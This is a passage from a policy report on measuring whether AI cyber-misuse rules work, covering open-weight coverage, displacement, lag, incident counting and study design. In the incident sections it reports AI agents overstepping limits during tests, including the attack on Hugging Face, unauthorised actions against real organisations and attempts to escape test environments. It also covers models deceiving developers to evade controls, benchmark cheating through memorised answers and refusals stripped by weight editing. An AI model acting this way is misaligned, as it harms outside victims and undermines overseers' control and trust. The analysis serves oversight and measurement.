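### Coverage

Coverage is the share of dangerous capability that people can get only from suppliers who follow the regime's rules. For one kind of harm:

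**coverage = 1 − (help from the best uncovered model ÷ help from the best covered model)**

A model's help to an attacker is the number of percentage points it adds to the attacker's chance of success. Suppose a regime covers nine of the world's ten developers, and the best of their models adds 10 points. The tenth developer releases an open-weight model that adds 7. Attackers can get 7 of the 10 points outside the regime, so it controls only 30% of the help even though it covers 90% of the developers.

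Benchmark scores can give a rough estimate of coverage for real models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested an open-weight model from a Beijing company on ExploitBench, where models try to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57, so a regime that applied to Anthropic but not Z.ai would have had coverage of about 63%. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in Anthropic's own tests GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On those results, coverage would be 11%.

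Coverage probably didn't fall that far. CAISI gave credit for partial exploits, while Anthropic's figure counts only complete ones. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, and by August it had a stronger model than Mythos Preview. But the comparison shows how one release abroad can reduce coverage even if every domestic company still complies.

### Where the uncovered capability comes from

Open-weight models leave the largest gap. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't see who uses the model and can never withdraw it, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. Users can also remove the model's trained refusals. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by editing its weights, and the model kept most of its ordinary abilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that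 the White House's voluntary framework does not yet cover open models.

Developers in other countries may have no duty to test their models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, and of these only the European Union legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

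Foreign clouds matter because the largest open-weight models are too big for most criminals to run on their own machines. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a study by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Kimi K3, one of the leading open models, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a suggested setup of 64 or more specialised chips. Most attackers would have to rent those chips, and a cloud company in a country without customer-check duties need not ask who they are. An assessor should calculate coverage twice, once with every open model and once with only those that fit on an attacker's own machine. In Mozilla's data, the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top score.

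Legal thresholds based on computing power leave a fourth gap. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives estimates of training compute alongside scores on a general capability index.

| Model | Estimated training operations | Capability score | Above the EU's 10²⁵ line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No |
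| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 | Yes |

The EU's threshold covers GPT-4 but not a far more capable model that used about a quarter as much computation. GPT-5 would also fall below the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws if the estimate of its computation is right.

### How many attackers switch

Suppose the developer in the invented example refuses all 180 malicious applicants flagged by its customer check, and 60% of them (108 attackers) switch to an uncovered model that gives 70% as much help as the restricted one. Together, those 108 get as much help as about 76 attackers would have had from the restricted model. The net effect is equivalent to stopping about 104 attackers, not 180.

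**net attackers stopped = attackers blocked × (1 − share who switch × share of help they keep)**

| Share who switch | They keep 40% of the help | They keep 70% | They keep 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 158 | 142 | 131 |
| 60% | 137 | 104 | 83 |
| 90% | 115 | 67 | 34 |

If everybody switches, the result is the number blocked times coverage, here 180 × 30%, or 54. This is the worst case, and the result improves as fewer people switch.

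Whether a regime passes can depend on how many blocked attackers switch to models or suppliers outside it. In the invented hospital example, an open-weight model that gave 70% of the help cut the number of prevented attacks from 60 a year to 18, below the minimum of 30. The figure of 18 assumes that every blocked attacker switches to the open model. If only 60% switch, the check prevents 35 attacks a year and passes. It fails if more than about 71% switch.

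The share of help is hard to estimate from a benchmark. AISI ran GLM-5.2 through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. An attacker who can't finish the attack alone gains nothing from a model that stalls at step 11, so testers should compare rates of completed attacks. They should also compare prices, because attackers can afford more attempts when each one costs less. A run of this kind cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6. At list prices, it would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

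### Delay as a result

Even if every blocked attacker eventually switches to a model or supplier outside the regime, the regime may have delayed them by several months, and defenders can use that time. Suppose that once defenders have a new model, they fix half of the remaining exposed systems every two months. If an equally capable open-weight model appears four months later, a quarter of the systems are still exposed. If defenders work more slowly, the same delay protects fewer systems.

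| Time before attackers have an equivalent model | Still exposed if defenders fix half every 2 months | Still exposed if they fix half every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% | 79% |
| 4 months | 25% | 63% |
| 7 months | 9% | 45% |
| 12 months | 2% | 25% |

The delay helps defenders only from the day they get access. A regime wastes part of it by shutting out small hospitals and volunteer programmers along with criminals. Developers outside the regime can also give defenders some time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it. In two weeks, defenders could fix about 15% of exposed systems at the faster rate and 5% at the slower one.

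Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026 after it gained access to Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and it shows everybody else where the flaw was. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, the model built working attacks from eight of them. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, also built working attacks from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, for about $1,000 each. An assessor should therefore count how many machines have been updated rather than how many fixes have been written.

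### Estimates of the lag

The usual way to calculate how far an open model lags behind closed ones is to find the first closed model that scored at least as well and count the months between the two releases (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). The research institute Epoch AI does this with its general capability index, and its *Open-weight models* lists the results since 2025. For cyber skills, AISI used 70 short tasks and a few simulated networks, while *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a separate Epoch index. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* gives a figure from Lyptus Research based on 291 tasks.

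| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
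| Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Lyptus, via The Decoder | 2026 | Cyber skills | 5.7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap narrowed by its tests. The newest estimate is longer, but it comes from a different test, so the two results together don't establish a trend.

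The true lag could be longer or shorter than these figures. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Memorised answers are one possible reason. The security firm Irregular found that code recalled from training had contributed to about 80% of GLM-5.3's successful searches for planted flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

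The usual calculation also looks backwards. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from a few months earlier, but this doesn't show how long June's best closed model will stay ahead. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. To judge a restriction on one model, an assessor should start with that model and record when a model outside the regime first matches it. Anthropic's ExploitBench test suggests that GLM-5.3 nearly caught up with Mythos Preview in about four months, but Lee and Barry's index puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models released before Mythos Preview, so by that measure it had not caught up. The assessor therefore has to decide in advance which tests will determine a match.

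### The attacks on South Korean banks

Between late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several South Korean financial firms and stole customer data. Shinhan Bank said the breach affected about 25,000 of its customers, and at least nine banks were reported targets, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026). CrowdStrike, an American security firm that published its findings on 7 October, believes with moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money.

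The attacker found weak points with ARTEX, a free Chinese network-testing program that runs on an outside AI model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek v4.1-flash was its main model. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). Press accounts also say the attacker asked "Claude" where to sell the data, but it isn't clear that an Anthropic model answered, because other companies' models were running inside Claude Code.

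| Model | Who could have checked the customer |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4.1-flash (open weights) | Nobody, if the attacker ran a downloaded copy; otherwise DeepSeek or a hosting company |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | Nobody, if the attacker ran a downloaded copy; otherwise Z.ai or a hosting company |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI or a reseller |
| A Claude model, if the attacker used one | Anthropic or a reseller |

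A customer check could therefore have applied to Grok, and perhaps to Claude, but no American rule would have reached the main model. Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, argues that an identity register would not have helped, because CrowdStrike traced the suspect through files the attacker had left open on the internet. This argument only concerns catching people afterwards, and monitoring might still have flagged a customer asking where to sell stolen bank data, though the attacker could have carried on with DeepSeek.

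The case proves that attackers use models outside the regime, but it does not prove displacement, since nobody has reported that a covered developer refused this attacker first. CrowdStrike found session histories on the attacker's server, which might show whether the attacker was refused or banned before moving to DeepSeek. Nobody has established how far the attacker would have got without AI, either.

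### Data that would reveal displacement

Threat reports sometimes name the models that attackers used. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help. Genians, a security company, found signs that the Kimsuky hacking group has used language models on its own machines. An assessor could record the models named in every such report and check whether the share outside the regime rises after a new restriction. This method would undercount the use of models outside the regime, because developers report only on their own services and a model run locally leaves no record with any supplier. The fairest sample is incidents in which investigators recovered the attacker's own files.

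Traffic to other hosts after a ban is more direct evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer bans 1,000 operators and shares their technical traces with companies that host open-weight models. Those companies find that 30 of the operators used their services in the month before the ban and 140 in the month after. At least 110 operators, or 11%, have switched, and any who run models at home or have changed their traces would add to that.

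Total traffic is much less useful. Mozilla found that eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had open weights in August, but low prices could easily explain that. The 18 days without Fable 5 are a flawed natural experiment. Honest and dishonest customers all had to go elsewhere at once, but Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on the fifth day, so a jump in open-weight traffic could have come from either the loss of Fable 5 or the new release.

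Developers that want to avoid a rule may also keep their models just below its threshold. To detect this, an assessor compares the number of models just under the line with the number just over it, before and after the law takes effect. If the counts were 7 and 6 before and are 12 and 2 afterwards, developers are probably limiting their training computation or underreporting it. Several open-weight models in Edwards and Emberson's data sit between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ operations, about half the EU's line. This is weak evidence of avoidance, because a developer could use nearly twice as much computation and still stay under the line, and a shortage of chips or money would produce the same cluster. The cluster also includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, although OpenAI has trained models far above the line. Public estimates are too rough to distinguish 9 × 10²⁴ from 11 × 10²⁴, so a proper test needs developers'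 own records.

### What a short lag implies

Some people think a short lag makes restrictions futile. Uren, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees, and reads a joint warning from the Five Eyes cyber agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that they no longer think it possible to keep such capabilities from malicious people. Others think a delay of a few months justifies the restrictions. The programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, agrees that time is running out for OpenAI's and Anthropic's restricted programmes, but wants defenders to use the best models to find and fix flaws in the time left. The hard part, jyn writes, is getting the fixes installed.

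The hospital example shows how either side could be right. The check prevents $10 million of damage a month and costs $5 million a month. Suppose an equally good open-weight model appears after four months and every blocked attacker switches to it. If the developer drops the check then, it has prevented $40 million of damage for $20 million, but if it keeps the check for the whole year, it has spent $60 million for the same benefit. These figures leave out attacks that fail later because hospitals used the four months to repair their systems, which may be the larger benefit. A developer that releases a stronger model every few months also has a new lead to protect each time.

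Customer checks by hosting companies could lengthen the lag. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. If every large host verified its customers, attackers without their own data centre might have to wait for those smaller models, and the lag would perhaps be closer to twelve months than four. A single large host that didn't verify its customers would remove this extra delay.

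## How to count the harms

Test results, customer checks and measures of displacement show how well a regime works along the way. To find out whether harm itself is falling, an assessor has to count it, which takes five steps:

1. Define which events count, and keep the definition fixed.
2. Decide who must report an event, and how soon.
3. Grade each event by severity.
4. Remove duplicates.
5. Divide the total by exposure, such as the number of sessions with a model or the hours that AI agents run.

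### Which events count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes a death or injury.
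- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies these four almost word for word, but the Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) sets a much shorter deadline. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice covers a wider range of harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the Code's deadlines for damage to infrastructure and for harm to people, rights, property or the environment. Congress has not passed a law on AI incidents, so the last row of the table shows the definition Anthropic proposed in June.

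| Rule | What counts | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The four kinds above | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Almost the same four | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has happened, or has enough facts to believe so |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer learns that its model was involved |
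| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |
| Anthropic's proposal | Much the same four, but stolen weights count even if nobody is hurt | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident, or has enough facts to believe it happened |

Both states also give developers 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

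The definition used can change the count more than any change in safety. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would count under Anthropic's proposal but not under California or New York law. California's SB 53 also has a second definition, for its whistleblower rules, under which a theft that damages only property counts too.

New York's original act covered any event that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The legislature then replaced that text with a narrower definition. Suppose developers have 40 safeguard failures a year that raise the risk without hurting anyone, and two incidents that injure somebody. The count would be 42 under the original definition and 2 under the current one, a 95% fall with no improvement in safety.

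The federal cyber-incident law of 2022, known as CIRCIA, shows why the unsettled definition that Khan describes matters for measurement. Someone who asks in 2030 whether the law reduced attacks will have no counts under that definition from the law's first four years to use as a baseline. An AI assessor can avoid this problem by applying a working definition to past events now. If the legal definition changes later, the assessor should count at least one full year under both definitions, so that readers can see how much of any change in the counts comes from the wording.

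Europe has separate reporting rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as their expected start date, but an EU law has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The draft guidance does not cover general-purpose models, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, so an assessor should keep the European count for high-risk systems separate from the one for general-purpose models.

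### What governments have published

Developers have had to report critical safety incidents to California since January 2026, but the public has not yet seen any figures. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, starting on 1 January 2027. The state's list of required reports, California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows nothing filed before that date. The submission page, California Office of Emergency Services' *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, takes reports from developers and the public but gives no totals. New York's first summary is due on 1 January 2028.

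In the EU, developers who follow the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) send their serious incident reports to the Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The Code tells developers to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when this is needed to reduce systemic risk, but has no similar measure for incident reports.

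Each of California's summaries will cover the incidents that the office has reviewed since the previous one, so an incident in November 2026 that staff review in February 2027 will appear in the second summary. Staff must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. They must also leave out of the summaries anything that would compromise trade secrets or security, and with so few frontier developers, even a short description could identify the company. An assessor could ask the office to publish at least the number of incidents by date and severity, and the number that involved a developer's internal use of a model. Staff will have the information on internal use because the reporting form includes a question about it.

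### Harm before release

The best-known AI incidents of 2026 happened before any release certificate would have applied. They all happened during testing, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and accessed non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Anthropic's models reached outside companies' systems after a configuration error gave them internet access. Narayan explains that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that would normally block risky cyber activity for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

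SB 53 requires a safety report when a developer deploys a model, but letting outsiders evaluate a model does not count as deployment. A certificate tied to release would also miss models that outsiders are still testing. An assessor should therefore count incidents separately for models in testing, in a restricted tier and on general release, and judge a release certificate only on the last two.

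| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, on 16 July |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | During tests going back to April | Anthropic, on 30 July |
| OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal | During testing | Australia's prime minister confirmed it in September |

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, and OpenAI took another four days to find that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic took at least three months to disclose an incident from its April tests, going by Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident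 in September.

If the Hugging Face attack had met each state's definition and both laws had been in force, OpenAI's report would have been due on 23 July in New York and on 4 August in California. But a developer that did not trace such an attack to its own agents would never miss a deadline, so victims and the companies that host AI models should be able to report incidents too.

The attack may not have met California's definition. As far as is publicly known, it injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. That leaves only the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer. The agents were in a test of hacking skill, not one designed to provoke deception, but lawyers could still disagree about whether they deceived OpenAI and whether any deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's official count for 2026 could therefore leave out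 the most widely discussed AI incident of the year.

### Severity and duplicates

A count that includes every unauthorised login will mostly measure minor events, while a count of catastrophes will usually be zero. Grading events lets an assessor report both. This scale is an illustration:

| Grade | Actual harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: a safeguard, a person or luck prevented it |
| 1 | Unauthorised access or action, with losses under $100,000 |
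| 2 | Losses of $100,000 to $10 million, or a serious injury |
| 3 | Losses above $10 million, or a death |
| 4 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or losses above $1 billion |

The fifty $30 million ransomware attacks that the FRONTIER Act's definition leaves out would appear here as fifty grade 3 events.

Two people should independently grade each event, giving separate grades for the harm it caused and the harm it could have caused, because a single grade would hide one or the other. The Medicare incident would probably be grade 1 for actual harm, since a government review found that the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data. The Hugging Face attack may not rank much higher on actual harm, but a UN scientific panel called it "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI.

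An incident's first grade is provisional because early reports are often wrong. Under the EU Code, developers must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. An assessor can record the grade at the first and final reports and publish how often it changed.

Removing duplicates requires a rule for what counts as one incident. Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, but few people would call that 700 incidents. Anthropic's breaches are harder to count because they affected three organisations, and malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. An assessor could reasonably publish both the number of victims, which hospitals care about, and the number of separate causes, which a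 regulator needs to tell whether developers keep making new mistakes.

The number of official reports may differ from the number of incidents. The EU Code lets developers add similar incidents to the report on the first one, so ten incidents could reach the AI Office as a single report. A developer could also report one event to California, New York and Brussels, producing three reports. A shared reference number would identify these duplicates, but governments would have to exchange reports. On 21 September, 22 national and EU leaders called for governments to share reports of serious incidents, but the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, did not sign.

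### Exposure

When use of AI agents grows quickly, the number of incidents can rise even as the rate per hour of use falls. An assessor should publish both figures, because a developer will prefer to cite the rate and a critic will prefer the total.

The denominator should measure the opportunity for harm. For an agent's own mistakes, that is usually hours or tasks. For ransomware against hospitals, it is the number of hospitals, because more essay-help sessions with students do not put more hospitals at risk. Dividing by sessions would make the attack rate fall as the product became more popular, even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

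Incidents in testing need their own denominator too. AISI found that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, a rate of about 8% for that test. Readers can't calculate a rate from the number of organisations that OpenAI's or Anthropic's models reached unless the developers also publish how many tests they ran.

### Where the reports come from

No single source sees all the harm, and each misses a different part of it.

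| Source | What it sees best | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports | Events inside the developer's company | The developer decides what meets the definition, and weak monitoring means fewer reports |
| Public incident databases | Events that reach the news | The count follows press attention, and victims who keep quiet are missing |
| Developers' threat reports | Misuse of the developer's own models | The developer selects the cases |
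| Insurers | What an incident cost | Uninsured victims are missing, and the count changes with the terms of the policies |
| Police | Crimes that victims report | Many victims don't report, and officers often can't tell whether AI played a part |

For the invented hospital example, an assessor would combine several of these. Hospitals and police could supply the number of attacks, insurers the cost, and developers the accounts involved. The hardest part is determining whether AI contributed at all. If the attacker who broke into the South Korean banks had not left files exposed, those attacks might have been recorded as ordinary hacking. Each record should therefore list AI involvement as confirmed, suspected or unknown. If half the attacks are "unknown", the assessor should publish the total with and without them.

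An assessor can also use the overlap between two sources to estimate how many incidents both missed, as with abusive accounts, but only if the sources are independent. Developers who follow the EU Code must monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A database entry may therefore prompt a mandatory report. The overlap would then be large even if both sources missed most incidents.

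### When better detection raises the count

The number of reports depends on three things:

**reports = incidents × share that someone detects × share of those that people report**

Suppose there are 200 incidents in the first year, and developers detect 30% of them and report every one they detect. The regulator receives 60 reports. In the second year there are only 150 incidents, but better monitoring catches 60% of them, so the regulator receives 90 reports, 50% more than the year before, even though incidents fell by 25%.

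A regime can easily raise the number of reported incidents itself. The EU Code also calls for developers to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents, so a company that starts to comply will probably hear about more of them. The Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to report, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether this principle will hold in practice. A famous incident has a similar effect. Anthropic's disclosure came ten days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and the attack could plausibly have led Anthropic to search its old test records. If it did, part of the summer's rise in incidents came from people looking harder.

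To separate changes in detection from changes in harm, an assessor can stage harmless incidents without telling the monitoring staff and measure what share they catch. In the example, dividing the 60 reports by a detection rate of 30% and the 90 reports by a rate of 60% gives the true totals of 200 and 150. The assessor can also count only the incidents that the old methods would have found. A simpler check is to compare the rise in incidents at each grade. A death or a closed hospital is hard to overlook even with poor monitoring, so a rise confined to grades 0 and 1 suggests better detection, while a rise at grade 3 is more likely to be real.

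### Too few events to see a change

Even a complete count of severe incidents may be too small to show whether harm has fallen. If there are 10 a year on average and nothing changes, there is still a 22% chance of 7 or fewer in any one year. A regulator who saw 7 incidents and announced a 30% improvement could easily be wrong.

The number of years an assessor needs depends on the yearly count before the change (a) and after it (b):

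**years needed on each side = 7.85 × (a + b) ÷ (a − b)²**

The figure 7.85 comes from two common standards. The assessor accepts a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| Severe incidents per year, before and after | Data needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 10 and 7 | About 15 years |
| 10 and 5 | Nearly 5 years |
| 100 and 70 | About 18 months |
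| 180 and 150 | Nearly 3 years |
| 180 and 120 | About 8 months |

Detecting a fall from 10 incidents a year to 7 takes about 30 years of data in total. Frontier developers now replace their models every few months, so the models and the rules would change before then. With ten times as many incidents, detecting the same 30% fall would take about three years.

The last two rows apply to the invented hospital claim, in which the regime had to prevent at least 30 of 180 attacks in one year. With one year of data on each side, an assessor could reliably detect a fall of about 50 attacks, but that alone would not show that the regime caused it. The assessor would probably detect the expected fall of 60, but a regime that prevented only the required 30 would often appear to have had no effect.

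These figures assume that incidents happen independently, which is optimistic for cyberattacks. One gang that breaks into a supplier may hit twenty hospitals in a week. If such clusters triple the variance of the yearly count, the 15 years become about 44. Counting causes instead of victims reduces this problem but leaves fewer events to count.

Counts are even less informative for catastrophes. By the rule of three, a single year without one is compatible with a true rate of up to three a year. Nobody believes the rate is that high, but only because of what else we know about the world.

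An assessor can get a larger sample by pooling data from countries that use the same definition of a severe incident and adopt similar rules at about the same time. Ten countries with 10 severe incidents each would provide 100. The assessor can also include less severe incidents, which are more common, but then has to show that they rise and fall with the severe ones.

### What near misses and control measures can add

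The EU Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. That is too loose for counting, since almost any error could have led to something worse. A narrower definition would require identifying the safeguard that prevented the incident. For example, it would count a case where an agent in a test tries to reach a real company's network and monitoring stops it before it gets in.

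Near misses matter because they happen more often than incidents and come earlier. In a paper described by Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before any reportable incident occurs. An assessor who waits for enough severe incidents will learn of such a change late. With 100 near misses a year, an assessor could detect a 30% fall after 18 months of counting.

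Fewer near misses can mean more harm. Suppose agents try to leave their test environment 100 times a year, and monitoring stops 95 of the attempts, so there are 95 near misses and 5 incidents. The next year the developer cuts its monitoring budget, and monitoring stops only 80 of 100 attempts. Near misses have fallen by 16%, but incidents have quadrupled. The assessor should track all the attempts and the share that get through, because the drop in near misses alone could be mistaken for an improvement.

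An assessor can use near misses as a stand-in for harm only after showing that a stable share of them turns into harm. This is difficult for the same reason that severe incidents were hard to count. Suppose there are 200 near misses one year and 10 severe incidents that began in the same way, a ratio of 5%. The next year, near misses fall to 140. At the same ratio, severe incidents would fall to 7. If the ratio doubled to 10%, they would rise to 14, but the assessor could not show that the ratio had changed, because the difference between 10 per 200 and 14 per 140 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

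The link between near misses and incidents is more believable if developers with more near misses per million agent-hours also have more incidents per million, year after year. The evidence would be stronger still if a particular change, such as better isolation of test environments, had reduced both at several companies. The assessor also needs each developer's results from staged incidents. Otherwise the company with the best monitoring will report the most near misses and look the most dangerous.

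Control measures have to meet the same standard. In the hospital example, the assessor can record the prediction that the customer check will prevent 60 attacks a year before the check starts, then compare it with what hospitals report. If attacks fall by roughly that number, that supports using test applications as an early sign of harm for this kind of attack. If testers with false identities stop getting in but attacks stay at 180, the assessor should stop treating the pass rate as a sign of harm.

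This kind of check is possible for ransomware because attacks are frequent enough to count. Biological weapons events are too rare to compare with any prediction, so nobody can confirm that a lower pass rate, or fewer near misses, means fewer deaths. An assessor can still report that a laboratory supplier or a developer stops more test applicants than before, and can estimate the effect using the chain from attempts to losses. The assessor should label the published figure "estimated from controls" and exclude it from any total of observed harms.

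## How to separate the regime's effect from other causes

An assessor can't tell why harm rose or fell from a count alone, even a complete one. In the invented hospital example, suppose ransomware attacks drop from 180 a year to 120 after the customer check begins. If the hospitals also installed better backups that year, attacks might have dropped just as far without the check. If attacks instead stay at 180, the check may still have prevented 60 while a new open-weight model made another 60 possible.

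In AI, several things that affect harm usually change at once. METR (2026) reports that developers launched four new frontier models during an eight-week laboratory trial. Over a year, attackers also get better tools, more people use AI, and defenders repair their systems. An assessor who only compares harm before and after the regime began will attribute the effects of all these changes to the regime. To avoid that, the assessor needs a comparison group that went through the same changes without the regime.

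| Design | What the assessor compares | What has to be true | Cases in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Customers or companies that a lottery puts under a check, and those it leaves out | Neither group affects the other | Apparently none for customer checks |
| Staggered opening | Organisations that get a restricted tier early, and those still waiting | Both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend | Anthropic's Project Glasswing, though Anthropic chose the order |
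| Legal threshold | Models or customers just above a line, and those just below it | Nobody can choose a side | Computing thresholds, though few models are near them |
| Sudden access change | Users who lose access, and similar users who keep it | Nothing else changes for only one group | Italy's ChatGPT ban; the Fable 5 suspension, which left no comparison group |

### Lotteries, waiting lists and thresholds

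Randomly assigning participants to two groups is the strongest design because, on average, every other cause then affects both groups equally. There are too few frontier developers to divide this way, but they have many thousands of customers. It would be unwise for a developer to drop its ordinary check for half of them, but it could add an extra step, such as a video interview, for a random half of applicants. Suppose each group has 100,000 applicants, and the developer later finds 30 abusive accounts among those interviewed and 60 among the rest. If the interview had no effect, a gap that large would occur about once in 500 trials. The comparison is fair only if the developer monitors both groups equally closely, and the developer still would not know whether the abusers kept out by the interview had gone elsewhere.

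Financial regulators have run pilots on part of a market. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) includes several in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission changed trading rules for only some stocks.

When a restricted tier opens in stages, the organisations still waiting can serve as a comparison group. For Project Glasswing, an assessor could compare successful attacks on the first partners with those on later partners that had not yet joined. But Anthropic chose the first partners, and they may already have been better defended. The early partners also fix software that everyone uses, which helps protect the waiting organisations too, so the comparison would understate the tier's benefit. Even without these problems, it would measure how much the tier helps defenders, not how many criminals the customer check keeps out.

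The order in which organisations get access could easily be random. When the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again before others, it could have chosen the first group by lottery from organisations of similar importance. For a few days, there would have been two comparable groups, one with access and one without.

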